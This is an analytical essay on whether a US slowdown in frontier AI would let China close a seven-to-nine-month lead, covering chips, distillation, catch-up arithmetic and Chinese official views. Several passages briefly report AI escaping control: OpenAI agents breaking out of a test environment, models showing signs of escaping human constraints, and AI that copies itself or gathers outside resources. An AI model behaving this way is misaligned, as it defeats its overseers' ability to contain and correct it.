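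But Chinese developers learn from American models and train on American chips, so an American slowdown might slow them too. As tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) point out in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, the gap that matters is therefore the one that would exist if the US slowed. They divide Chinese capability into a part that comes from domestic chips, talent and data, and a part that comes from the US through smuggled chips, copied outputs, purchased training material, espionage and the use of American models in research.

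### The size of the lead

Between 2023 and the end of 2025, every model at the frontier was American, and Chinese models trailed by seven months on average, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. The gap was never less than four months or more than 14. Epoch has since found a gap of six to seven months between GLM 5.3, from the Beijing company Zhipu, and Claude Opus 5.5, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. Epoch measures the gap as the time between the release of an American model with a given score and the release of a Chinese model that matches it. The score, called the Epoch Capabilities Index, combines the results of many benchmarks (standardised tests). Epoch estimates the ability of each model and the difficulty of each test together, so it can compare models that took different tests, and a good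 result on a hard test counts for more.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) evaluates models partly with tests that no developer could have trained on. In May 2026, it estimated that DeepSeek V4, then the most capable Chinese model it had evaluated, was about eight months behind leading US models, based on nine benchmarks covering cybersecurity, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. The UK's AI Security Institute found that the best Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download, matched closed models released four to seven months earlier. That gap had been six to ten months for most of 2025, NDTV reports.

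The lowest figures come from the Intelligence Index in Artificial Analysis' *AI Trends*, which combines nine evaluations into a score out of 100. In July, *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) converted the index score of Kimi K3, a new model from the Chinese company Moonshot, into a lag of about a month and a half behind the American frontier, or three months on the longer trend. On Epoch's index, the same model was five to six months behind. The two indexes measure different things. Agent tasks and short coding problems made up 58% of Artificial Analysis' index at the time, and Kimi K3's coding was close to the best American work. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, it was still behind GPT-5.2 Pro, then seven months old.

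Some analysts concluded that the US had lost its lead. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute published a report called "China has caught up in frontier AI", quoted in Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*. In October, Bloomberg Intelligence put the best Chinese models 3% behind, down from 15% earlier in the year, according to The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026). That figure compares scores of 81.1 and 83.4 on a single benchmark, LiveBench. Scores bunch together as models approach the top of a test. By late November, American companies had released new models and Artificial Analysis had changed its tests. Claude Fable 5.2 then scored 65 on its index, and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 47. The gap looks smallest just after a Chinese company releases a flagship model and largest just before the next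 one.

The gap also varies by skill. In a preliminary test by UK AISI / CAISI (2026), Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company network, while the best American models averaged 28.5. In a test on 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome, Kimi K3 never took full control of the target, while the best American models did so about 20 times. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations reads these results as a gap of about six months in cybersecurity.

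All of these estimates measure how long ago American models were as good as Chinese ones are today. If the US halted, China would have to reach the present American level, which may take longer than that. scaling01 estimated in July that Chinese models would match Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview 11 months after its April announcement if the national trend continued. On the steeper trends of Moonshot and Zhipu, it would take just under nine months.

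Comparing release dates also understates the US lead. Anthropic's employees were using Mythos Preview by 24 February, six weeks before the company announced it. American companies often keep their best models to themselves for months, while Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* therefore adds two months to Epoch's average gap of seven. The true figure is uncertain because only the companies know which unreleased models they have.

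### Chips

The US has far more computing power than China, but the published ratios differ because they compare different things. In The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal*, Nicolas Miailhe, a co-founder of the diplomacy group AI Safety Connect, says the US has roughly 75% of the world's AI compute and China 15%, a ratio of five to one. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* puts it at about six to one, comparing the chips installed in the US with everything available to Chinese firms, including what they rent abroad. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank in Washington, compares only the leading AI companies and arrives at sixteen to one.

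China is at least ten years behind in making the best chips, according to Hindustan Times' *China's AI Firms Are Addicted to Nvidia Chips*. At the low numerical precision that much AI work now uses, Huawei's forthcoming Ascend 950DT can do 2 quadrillion operations a second, while Nvidia's Rubin R200 can do 35 to 50 quadrillion, depending on the task. Huawei makes up some of the difference by linking hundreds of thousands of weaker chips. DeepSeek is training its next flagship model, V5, on Huawei hardware, which will be the best test so far of whether domestic chips can support training at this scale.

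Until then, Chinese companies rely heavily on Nvidia. Some of its chips reach China illegally. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) estimates that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts have ended up there. Chinese companies also rent Nvidia chips in data centres in Malaysia and Indonesia. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that rented chips make up about a fifth of China's AI compute, but a third of what it can use to train the most advanced models, because they sit in larger clusters. In April, ChinaTalk estimated that rented chips made up more than a third of China's AI compute, so these figures are imprecise.

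A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is meant to stop Chinese companies from renting advanced chips overseas. Suppliers now need a licence to send these chips to an overseas data centre that gives Chinese-owned companies the equivalent of more than roughly 760 Nvidia H100 chips. Some operators that already serve Chinese companies have until 17 February 2027 to get permission to continue, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026).

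ChinaTalk's model suggests that the rule adds about six months to the American lead in compute, though not necessarily in capability, because Chinese developers can still copy American ones. The gain depends on enforcement. Each additional tenth of China's rented compute that the rule blocks sets Chinese compute back by a little over a month by the end of 2028. The rule exempts chips that only run recommendation systems and does not yet cover data centres inside the US, and front companies could get round it.

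The first reported effects are large. A person familiar with Moonshot told Reuters that the company's major releases, now about six months apart, could come more than a year apart if it lost all access to overseas compute. Zhipu's GLM-5.5, due in November, may slip into 2027, though the rule cannot explain the whole delay because the model was already late when the rule appeared. EconoTimes' *Chinese AI model development slows as US chip curbs tighten* (2026) reports that Tencent has also postponed its next model. Other companies may suffer less than Moonshot. Paul Triolo, a consultant at DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, told VOA that Moonshot and Alibaba depend most on overseas data centres, while Zhipu and DeepSeek have been working with Huawei.

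### How much China copies

ChinaTalk describes Chinese developers as "drafting" behind American ones, the way a cyclist rides close behind the leader to face less wind. Followers can read published research, learn new methods from people who move between companies, and skip approaches that American companies have already shown don't work. They can also wait for specialised training data to become cheap, or train on the outputs of American models, which is called distillation.

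Distillation has become more valuable because American companies now spend more than half their compute on training methods related to reinforcement learning, up from a twentieth in early 2024. In these methods, a model tries many approaches to a problem and learns from those that work. The search is expensive, but another company can copy the successful answers cheaply once it sees them. Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* describes an experiment in which DeepSeek trained a small model on 800,000 examples written by its own strongest model, raising the small model's score on a mathematics test from 14.6% to 45.8%.

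Anthropic reported in September 2026 that five Chinese companies had collected more than 180 million messages from its models in five months. The same month, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of industrial-scale distillation, according to The Next Web. In November a US official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason the gap has narrowed, but two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Moonshot attributes Kimi K3's improvement to changes in the model's design and denies that distillation caused it.

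IFP has made the most careful estimate of how much distillation narrows the US lead. Based on the past relation between compute and capability, it calculates that a sixteen-to-one compute advantage should put American companies about 13 months ahead, and it estimates that distillation cuts that lead by 6.5 months. Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft puts the current gap at three to six months and also thinks it could almost double without distillation. ChinaTalk suspects that drafting of all kinds narrows the gap by slightly more than 6.5 months. But IFP had little evidence beyond experiments like DeepSeek's, in which a small model learned from a much stronger one, and a model close to the frontier may gain less.

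If estimates like these are right, a US slowdown might slow AI development worldwide. In *America First*, mtslive points out that people often hold two conflicting beliefs: that China would overtake America if America slowed, and that China keeps up by copying America. The essay calls its conclusion speculation and proposes measuring how much of each foreign model derives from American ones.

American companies are trying to stop the copying. Anthropic says its new defences have cut the data that distillers collect by 90 to 99%. OpenAI says its testers used to recover a model's hidden reasoning in 54% of attempts and now do so in under 1%. But Anthropic expects attackers to find ways round its defences. Hiding the reasoning also protects some skills better than others. A model that writes software, for example, has to show the customer its code and many of the steps it took, so a Chinese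 developer can run the code to see whether it works and train on the successes.

### Could China keep going alone?

Chinese labs invent methods as well as copy them. mtslive notes that they pioneered several techniques now central to the design of American companies' models, and DeepSeek became famous in January 2025 for getting strong results from few chips. More than half of the world's leading AI researchers are of Chinese origin, although many work in the US. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* cites a study of 100 such researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 of whom still did in 2025.

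Ingenuity is unlikely to replace compute entirely. Companies with more chips can run more experiments, and they can copy Chinese discoveries too. Epoch AI doubts that what followers learn from leaders could make up for a tenfold gap in compute. Even a company that understood a rival's new method on the day of release would need perhaps three months to train a model with it, and the leader would keep improving its own models in the meantime. Epoch also notes that MiniMax and Zhipu use much more compute on experiments than on final training runs. That suggests copying saves them less than people suppose, but it also means they do a good deal of their own research, which would continue if the US stopped.

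Critics argue that export controls, the US limits on selling or renting out advanced chips, push China to make its own versions of the products it can no longer buy. Triolo told the newsletter aiproem that the controls had set off a broad Chinese effort in chips, chipmaking tools, memory and software. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, makes much the same argument, though his company has a financial interest in selling chips to China.

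In Rhodium's scenarios, strict enforcement of export controls would raise the American advantage in compute from 6:1 to 12:1 in 2027. By 2030 it would be 17:1 if Chinese chipmaking grew slowly and 5:1 if it grew fast. If Washington instead let Chinese companies rent from American cloud providers, the 2030 ratio would be 5:1 with slow growth and 3:1 with fast growth. The controls therefore leave the US further ahead in both cases, unless they cause Chinese chipmaking to grow fast instead of slowly. Rhodium expects Beijing to pursue self-reliance whatever Washington does, which makes that less likely. In any case, a US slowdown of a year or two starting in 2027 would fall in the period when China is shortest of chips.

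### The arithmetic of catching up

Measure both countries' progress in months of work at today's speed, and suppose that they normally move equally fast. Let *L* be the American lead, *s* the fraction by which the US slows (1 for a full halt, 0.5 for half speed) and *t* the share of that slowdown that passes through to China. China then draws level after

*L* / [*s* × (1 − *t*)] months.

Take a lead of eight months. If the US drops to half speed and China does not slow at all, China gains half a month every month and draws level after 16. If half of the American slowdown passes through, China moves at three-quarters speed, gains only a quarter of a month each month and needs 32. A full American halt gives 8 months with no pass-through and 16 with half. Other estimates of the lead give these results, in months:

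| Estimate of the lead | Lead | US halts, no pass-through | US halts, half passes through | US at half speed, no pass-through | US at half speed, half passes through |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| scaling01, from Artificial Analysis' index | 3 | 3 | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| UK AI Security Institute, low end | 4 | 4 | 8 | 8 | 16 |
| Epoch AI, average for 2023–2025 | 7 | 7 | 14 | 14 | 28 |
| CAISI, May 2026 | 8 | 8 | 16 | 16 | 32 |
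| ChinaTalk, including unreleased models | 9 | 9 | 18 | 18 | 36 |
| scaling01, time to match Mythos Preview | 11 | 11 | 22 | 22 | 44 |

The most credible estimates put the US lead at 7 to 9 months. With that lead, China would catch up in 7 to 18 months if the US halted development, and in 14 to 36 months if the US continued at half speed. Within this range of leads, uncertainty about how much a US slowdown would also slow China affects these timelines more than uncertainty about the lead itself.

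IFP's figures offer one way to estimate the pass-through. Suppose that Chinese developers working alone would be 13 months behind the frontier, and that copying closes half of whatever gap remains between their own work and the frontier. Their models then start 6.5 months behind. When the US halts, their own work advances by a month every month, but there is less left to copy, so their models gain only half a month. They catch up after 13 months, the same time it would take without copying. In the formula, this is a lead of 6.5 months with half of the slowdown passing through. If copying instead kept their models a fixed 6.5 months ahead of their own work until China caught up, nothing would pass through and China would need only 6.5 months.

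Under the proportional version, ending distillation would keep Chinese models weaker in the meantime but would not allow a longer pause. If American companies stopped all copying of their models and then halted development, their lead would grow to 13 months, but the halt would no longer slow China, which would still catch up 13 months after the halt began. This calculation is too simple, since Chinese developers also use what they have copied to do further research, but it suggests that combining the longer lead with the pass-through would partly count the same months twice. In May 2026, Anthropic said it hoped for a lead of 12 to 24 months if the US closes off both chips and distillation. That lead should not be combined with a pass-through of half.

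Limits on chips slow China's own research. Suppose they cut Chinese progress to three-quarters of its normal speed and nothing else affected it. A seven-month American lead would then last 28 months instead of 14 if the US worked at half speed, but only a little over nine months instead of seven if it stopped completely.

China might also speed up. Qian examines its most commonly cited advantages and finds none that would help it much during a slowdown of this length. China generates about twice as much electricity as the US, but power is of little use for training without advanced chips and memory. Companies in both countries train largely on the same internet text, and Chinese companies still buy specialised data from abroad. They pay about an eighth of what leading American companies do, which makes it hard to lure researchers home.

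How soon China would catch up also depends on how the US slows. Halving the compute of American companies would not halve their speed. If a sixteen-to-one advantage in compute gives a lead of 13 months, and each doubling adds the same amount, then each doubling adds a little over three months. Cutting the advantage to eight to one would reduce the lead over Chinese developers working alone from 13 months to just under 10. The lead would then stay there as long as compute kept growing equally fast in both countries. ChinaTalk concludes from similar reasoning that limits on compute would take away a chunk of the US lead but probably not all of it.

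### What a lead in months leaves out

China would find it easier to catch up with the US than to overtake it. The Hindustan Times article cites experts on Chinese AI who compare the country's developers to a water-skier, who may at times go faster than the boat but never passes it. Once Chinese developers reached the frontier, they would have nobody to follow and would have to find the next advance with far fewer chips than American companies have. Even if they matched the best American model, they could run fewer copies of it. Chinese companies can already lead in some areas, however. Kimi K3 took first place in July in a public contest for building web pages, and it equaled the best American model at writing efficient code for AI chips. Whether China could overtake the US matters only to the security version of the argument, not the futility version.

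The table also treats each country's progress as visible to the other, but companies can slow their releases without slowing their research. ChinaTalk considers a rule that would make American companies hold new models back for an extra six months of safety tests, which would delay releases without slowing capabilities. If drafting is worth about six months, Chinese developers would lose about six months of new models to learn from, and the true gap might stay the same or even widen, provided nobody stole the unreleased models. A ban on training new models that still let companies release those they had already trained would have the opposite effect, because Chinese developers would keep getting better models to copy after American research had stopped.

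Recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds its successors without human help, could change all of these figures. Rhodium describes a disagreement about whether the first country to reach it would gain a decisive lead or the effects would arrive gradually. If it tripled the speed of research and the US reached it seven months before China, the US would use those months to make as much progress as it would in 21 months at today's speed. China would still be seven months behind, but the gap in ability would be three times as large.

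The same acceleration could also erase the US lead if the US had slowed down. If American companies were working at half of today's speed and China, seven months of progress behind, tripled its speed, China would catch up in under three months, instead of the 14 it would take at today's speed. China is thought to be closest to the US in using AI agents to write software, which is also the most useful skill for automating AI research, and ChinaTalk believes Chinese developers have copied most in this area. The US would therefore be less likely to be suddenly overtaken if it slowed before either country had automated AI research than if it slowed afterwards, provided that the US slowdown ended, or China slowed too, before Chinese developers automated the research themselves.

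## Is China racing to superintelligence, and would it slow down too?

How long an American lead would last after a slowdown depends partly on how China responds. If the US had an eight-month lead and slowed to half speed, with no pass-through to China, China would catch up in 16 months at its present speed. It would take less than 11 months if it sped up by a quarter, and 32 months if it slowed by a quarter. If it also slowed to half speed, it would never catch up.

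People often defend premise 1, that China would not slow its AI development just because the US did, by saying that China is racing to superintelligence. That combines three claims:

- Chinese companies are trying to build superintelligence.
- The Chinese state is trying to build it.
- Neither would slow down if the US did.

Evidence that China is not racing to superintelligence makes a Chinese superintelligence less likely, but it does not show that China would slow down if the US did. A government that wants AI for its factories and hospitals might carry on at its usual speed whatever the US did, because it was never responding to American superintelligence, whereas one racing only because it fears American superintelligence might be glad to stop, as in the trust game.

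### What Chinese companies want

Some Chinese companies say they want to build superintelligence. At a conference in September 2025, Eddie Wu, chief executive of the technology company Alibaba, said superintelligence was the final goal and artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most mental work, was only a starting point. In his roadmap, AI first learns from human knowledge, then acts on its own to assist people, and finally improves itself until it surpasses them, a process called recursive self-improvement. Alibaba had already promised to spend 380 billion yuan, about $53 billion, on cloud computing and AI over three years, and Wu said it would spend more. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, told a Chinese interviewer in 2024 that his company's goal was AGI.

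Wu was also advertising, since Alibaba sells computing power and customers who expect superintelligence will want a lot of it. His budget is about $18 billion a year, which is modest by American standards. Global Times' *How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Anthropic pays SpaceX alone about $1.25 billion a month for computing, or $15 billion a year, and has promised Amazon more than $100 billion over ten years.

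The companies' aims would matter less if the Chinese government decided to restrain them. In November 2020, Chinese regulators halted the stock-market listing of Ant Group, Alibaba's financial affiliate, two days before its shares were due to trade. With that power, the government could probably make AI companies slow down at home, though it could not recall models they had already released for anyone to download.

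### What the Chinese state wants

People who argue that the Chinese state is racing usually cite its 2017 plan to become a world leader in AI by 2030. In March 2025 the national planning agency announced a venture fund intended to attract about 1 trillion yuan ($138 billion) over 20 years, though it covers quantum technology and hydrogen storage as well as AI. The armed forces are also interested in AI, and China's 2019 defence white paper described "intelligent warfare" as on the horizon.

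Military interest in AI is weaker evidence of a race to superintelligence than it may seem, because drones, target recognition and faster command systems need much narrower AI. These uses give the armed forces a reason to resist a general halt to AI progress, but less reason to resist limits on only the largest general-purpose systems. In September 2026, Sun Lei, China's deputy permanent representative to the United Nations, urged governments to approach military AI carefully to avoid miscalculation and an arms race, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*.

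Most of China's AI policy is about using the technology. In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, published a plan called "AI Plus", which sets targets for adoption rather than capability. It aims for AI agents and smart devices to reach more than 70% adoption by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. A government with these priorities needs good models, but it does not need to have them first, and cheap copies of the previous year's best models are often good enough.

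In October 2026, Rendall and colleagues concluded that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence". They see neither the secrecy nor the technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race, and they do not think China is obviously talking or acting, at least in public, as if it wants to beat the US to superintelligence. The popularity of Chinese open-weight models supports their conclusion, because a government that expected the best model to decide the balance of power would be unlikely to let its companies give theirs away. Global Times puts the Chinese share of downloads on the model-sharing site Hugging Face at 41%, more than the American share.

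Chinese companies may also be giving models away because China is behind. Free models win users and undercut American prices, and Beijing could forbid them once Chinese companies had something worth keeping secret. Public behaviour also can't rule out a hidden project, although one on an American scale would take a large share of China's scarce advanced chips, and the companies now using those chips would notice. Rendall and colleagues qualify their conclusion with "yet", and they cite a contrary NBC News report from October 2025 that China was starting to talk about superintelligence. Their conclusion seems right for the Chinese state, but it fits Alibaba less well.

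### How Chinese officials think about loss of control

Chinese regulators have planned for loss of control over AI since at least September 2024, when an AI safety framework issued under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China first described the risk. The regulators could not rule out that a future AI might obtain outside resources, copy itself, become self-aware and compete with humans for control. The September 2025 version added that such an AI might first make a sudden and unexpectedly large leap in intelligence. It also made "preventing loss of control" a governing principle, which an expert writing on the regulator's website explained as a guard against threats to human survival.

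At the time of the first framework, Sheehan (2024), in *China’s Views on AI Safety Are Changing*, judged that safety had risen on Beijing's list of priorities but remained tied up with geopolitical competition and technological advancement. Sheehan follows Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank in Washington. Two years later the concern reached Qiushi, the Communist Party's main theoretical journal. Qing Yuan (2026), in *How Should the Practical Challenges of Global AI Governance Be Met?*, wrote there on 16 November that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints. During an intelligence explosion, the essay continues, AI might develop goals that differ from what humans expect, and might even threaten human survival. Sheehan called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in so authoritative an outlet, according to *Trump on superintelligence*,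 a November 2026 post on LessWrong. Qiushi's website ran the passage again on 27 November in a shorter piece, *What Practical Challenges Does Global AI Governance Face?*

The warning takes up one sentence of a long essay that is mostly about deepfakes, attacks on power grids, developing countries' lack of computing power and the failings of international institutions. Like Amodei, Qing Yuan complains that technology keeps advancing faster than governance, but proposes speeding up governance rather than slowing AI down. That would require better tools for detecting risks, tracing software flaws and responding to emergencies. Qing Yuan also says countries should draw red lines that nobody may cross and keep AI under human control, while leaving industry reasonable room to experiment and getting the full value of AI for the real economy.

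A more direct commentary appeared on Qiushi's website after the July break-in at Hugging Face. *Who Takes the Blame if AI Gets Out of Control?* (Zhong Yan, 2026) describes how OpenAI's agents escaped their test environment, quotes Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20% chance that AI gets completely out of control, and reports that more and more people see the risk as real, but says the answer is by no means to refuse to develop AI. It criticises the European Union for regulation that holds back innovation and the US for paying too little attention to safety, and asks the world's leading AI companies to proceed with caution.

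Binding rules lag behind the warnings, and the safety frameworks are only guidance. Since August 2023, companies that offer chatbots and similar services to the Chinese public have had to register them and pass a security assessment if the services could influence public opinion. Since September 2025, they have also had to label AI-generated content. These rules show that Beijing is willing to burden its own AI companies, but they deal mainly with what the public sees, and a company could obey all of them while building superintelligence. More rules may follow. In November 2026 the planning agency promised to speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, as the Chinese outlet ifeng reported in *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'*. Such standards could slow development if they required tests before training or release, but the promise leaves open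 whether they will.

Chinese scientists go further than officials. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences told a panel with the US senator Bernie Sanders that nobody has a practical way to make superintelligence safe enough. He appears in MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a collection of such statements. MIRI is an American institute that campaigns for a halt, so it had an incentive to pick the most encouraging ones. But Chinese state media have also published Zeng's views. China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026), subtitled "Better slow than sorry", is an interview he gave to a commentator from the People's Daily, the party's newspaper. Macau Post Daily also printed it. In the interview, Zeng warns against an arms race and argues that one country might build the first superintelligence alone, but that making it safe for everyone will take global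 cooperation.

The blog post *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* reports that most such statements are in Chinese, on Chinese platforms, often from speeches to Chinese audiences that nobody promoted abroad. That is good evidence that the scientists, at least, are sincere and not trying to lull foreigners. It is weaker evidence of what the leaders they advise believe, since those leaders also hear from people worried about falling behind. The Straits Times reports that on 13 September Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, warned that the most advanced American models could endanger the computer networks China depends on most, naming Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber. A country that fears American AI has reason to strengthen its own.

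### How China received Amodei's proposal

Chinese officials and state media criticised the slowdown proposal in Amodei's essay of 12 September 2026. NDTV's *Chinese Media Slams Anthropic CEO's AI Slowdown Call As "Cold War Playbook"* quotes an editorial in Global Times, a state-backed tabloid, which charged that the true aim was to curb Chinese AI through technological barriers and regulation, uphold Washington's "monopolistic hegemony" in advanced technology and exclude China from AI governance. China's commerce ministry called the essay further proof that the US was pursuing technological hegemony, according to Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*. The foreign ministry was milder. Its spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said that fear-mongering and "vicious competition" would hamper governance, and that all sides should promote open and inclusive development. He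 did not discuss the speed of AI development in the remarks that Qi (2026) quotes in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*.

One complaint was that the companies did not mean what they said about slowing down. Zhang Xiaorong, who directs a technology research institute in Beijing, told Global Times that front-runners were trying to turn a short-term lead into lasting barriers for everyone else. Global Times pointed out that Amodei's essay appeared the day after news of Anthropic's plans to raise $100 billion on the stock market, that Anthropic was still buying computing power for the next decade, and that OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra earlier that month. Ma Jihua, a telecoms analyst, told Qi that "no company will actually slow down" and that each wanted the others to stop while it kept going. This is premise 1 with the countries reversed, since each side expects the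 other to talk about restraint and carry on developing AI.

The other complaint was about what Amodei wanted from Washington. He had asked it to deny China powerful chips and chipmaking equipment, and to stop smuggling, remote access and distillation. Xiang Ligang, a technology commentator quoted in The Tribune's *Chinese Media dubs Dario Amodeis call to slowdown AI development as hostile*, found it contradictory to say that pacing would eventually need China's cooperation while trying to widen the American lead. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University noted that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models. But she also takes the danger of AI seriously. In April 2025, according to MIRI, she called for trust between the two countries to "address the existential risks of AI". *Beyond the AI race*, from Tsinghua's security centre, CISS, likewise lists loss of control among the reasons for the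 US and China to discuss safety standards, risk evaluation and communication in a crisis.

The hostility is therefore poor evidence of how China would respond to a real American slowdown. Commentators were reacting to a plan that combined a slowdown with measures against China, proposed by a company head whom the president contradicted the next day. Even the Global Times editorial did not dispute the danger, and argued that excluding China would increase the risk of losing control of AI. The reaction does show that an announcement alone will not persuade Beijing, and that many Chinese observers will see a slowdown tied to tighter chip controls as an attempt to hold China back.

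### Does American talk of a race create one?

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge, argues in his chapter *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2026) that the story of China racing to superintelligence for lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Rendall and colleagues adopt this view and base on it their warning that the US, by racing, could convince China to start racing too.

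Americans have given China plenty of reason to believe that the United States is racing to superintelligence. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. In August 2026 Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, wrote that it was important to speed up American innovation and "slow geopolitical rivals". GCSP's *America and China can be allies against AI catastrophe* (2026) quotes Trump as saying in July that America's goal "must be to dominate the future". A Chinese planner who took these statements at face value would have to prepare for an opponent with superintelligence. Those preparations would look to Washington like the race that American officials had been describing.

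Rendall and colleagues suspect that commercial interest helps sustain the story of a race. Much of the lobbying comes from technology companies, which know more about AI than the officials they lobby and gain from policies that treat it as a contest. Rendall and colleagues compare this to earlier cases in which groups with inside knowledge exaggerated foreign threats. *When the Chips Are Down* (2026), by Ó hÉigeartaigh and three co-authors, examines the companies' role, and Rendall and colleagues cite it for the further point that a race encourages secrecy. They also note that the US government has not consistently acted as if it were racing, since it has allowed Nvidia to sell its H200 chips to China under certain conditions.

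The argument has weaknesses. China published its plan to lead the world in AI in 2017, before most of the American rhetoric, and Wu's roadmap to superintelligence was his own. American fears may be exaggerated but still have some basis. In 2024, Aschenbrenner predicted that Beijing would make extraordinary efforts to compete once it recognized what AGI could do, not that it was already racing. The technology itself may lead to that recognition. Chen Yixin was alarmed by what particular American models could do to Chinese networks, and he would have had the same reason for alarm without the rhetoric. American actions probably also matter more than rhetoric. Qing Yuan objects to repeated rounds of export controls, which would remain in place even if Washington softened its language.

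These objections are reasons to expect less from a change of tone, but they are not evidence that China is already racing. If Beijing has not yet recognized the importance of superintelligence, as Aschenbrenner supposed, Washington risks alerting it by loudly declaring that superintelligence decides everything.

### Imitation, indifference or a sprint

China could respond to an American slowdown by slowing too, carrying on as before, or speeding up to take the lead. The evidence about which it would choose is mixed.

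| Evidence | Response it suggests | Why it is not decisive |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba and DeepSeek state that they want AGI or superintelligence | Sprint | They are short of chips, and the state can restrain them |
| State policy favours applying AI across the economy | Indifference | Wider use creates demand for better models |
| The armed forces want AI | Indifference | Most military uses do not need superintelligence |
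| The state security minister fears American models | Sprint, to close the gap | The fear should ease if American models stop improving |
| Official documents and Qiushi warn of loss of control | Imitation | They call for faster governance and do not propose slower development |
| Chinese commentators reject Amodei's plan | Indifference | The plan included measures against China |

To sprint toward superintelligence, China would need a motive and enough chips. The motive would be a belief that whoever gets there first wins everything. American officials say this openly, but Chinese official statements mostly describe AI as a source of growth and of shared risk. China also cannot quickly make or import enough chips to speed up much, though the state could pool those that its companies now hold separately. The clearest signs of a sprint would be such pooling, an end to open-weight releases,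 and tighter secrecy around leading researchers.

China would imitate a US slowdown only if its leaders believed that the US had really slowed and had done so out of fear of the technology. An actual slowdown would be more convincing on both points than any essay, because American companies would not give up revenue just for show. Chinese officials who already worry about losing control of AI would then have a stronger case at home. But they would be arguing against a policy of putting AI everywhere by 2030, and against colleagues who saw the US slowdown as a chance to catch up.

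So if the US slowed without consulting China, China would most likely carry on much as before, at least for the first several months. That supports premise 1. It is much weaker evidence about what Beijing would do if the US offered to slow on condition that China did the same, because the American proposals to slow down that the Chinese have heard so far have mostly come with proposals to hold China back. Qing Yuan lists joint risk assessment among the projects that have stalled because the great powers trust each other less and less, and blames unilateral export controls for part of that distrust. The essay recommends building trust first on less sensitive subjects, such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief, but AI is improving so fast that this could take too long.

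## Is losing the lead worse than the danger that slowing would reduce?

Premise 3 is that losing some or all of the American lead would be worse than the danger a slowdown would reduce. *The AI Race Isn’t Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026), an article by two law professors, quotes officials who hold this view. Vice President JD Vance warned that a pause for safety could leave Americans "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I." Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, ordering the armed forces to adopt AI, said that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

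### What a Chinese lead could mean

The case that Chinese primacy would be a disaster starts with military power. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024), Aschenbrenner compares the effect of superintelligence to the Gulf War of 1991. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in, but the American-led coalition's technology was 20 to 30 years ahead. The coalition won the ground war in 100 hours and lost 292 people, while Iraq lost between 20,000 and 50,000. Aschenbrenner expects billions of automated scientists to make a century of military progress in less than a decade, so a country one to three years behind might be as outmatched as Iraq was. He thinks a lead of a few months could be decisive if AI improved itself fast enough.

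He doubts that nuclear weapons would protect the loser. Better sensors could find submarines and mobile launchers, swarms of tiny drones could sabotage warheads, and robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for every incoming missile. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei imagines a data centre that does the work of 100 million geniuses, with 10 million each assigned to strategy, drone manufacture, weapons research and intelligence. He writes that a country three years behind could be like medieval swordsmen facing US Marines of the Second World War.

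Chinese control might also be permanent. Dictators have always depended on soldiers and police who might one day refuse an order. Aschenbrenner argues that robots would not refuse, and that AI able to watch everyone and detect lies would end coups and revolts. He admits that he does not know Beijing's intentions. He wants societies to keep the ability to correct their mistakes, which permanent rule by anyone would take away, so his argument does not depend on American values being the right ones. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes Amodei as writing in January that "AI-enabled authoritarianism terrifies me", and that China, which already runs a high-tech surveillance state, is the country most likely to overtake the US. In May, Anthropic described a possible 2028 in which authoritarian governments shape the rules for AI and the best models automate repression.

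Losing the lead could do serious harm even without conquest. *AI Race*, a ChinaTalk article by Prasad and Welch that responds to the 2023 pause letter, compares AI to the naval rivalry between Britain and Germany before 1914, in which neither country could win for good but each feared being behind at any moment. If China had economically transformative AI first, its economy could pull further ahead every year. That could also matter in a war, since the larger economies eventually won the Second World War against enemies that had started with better forces. Prasad and Welch also worry that Xi Jinping might attack Taiwan while he had the chance if China caught up with the US but expected to fall behind again. They argue that the US should keep competing unless concerns about existential safety become "overwhelming", so even their case depends on how large the danger is.

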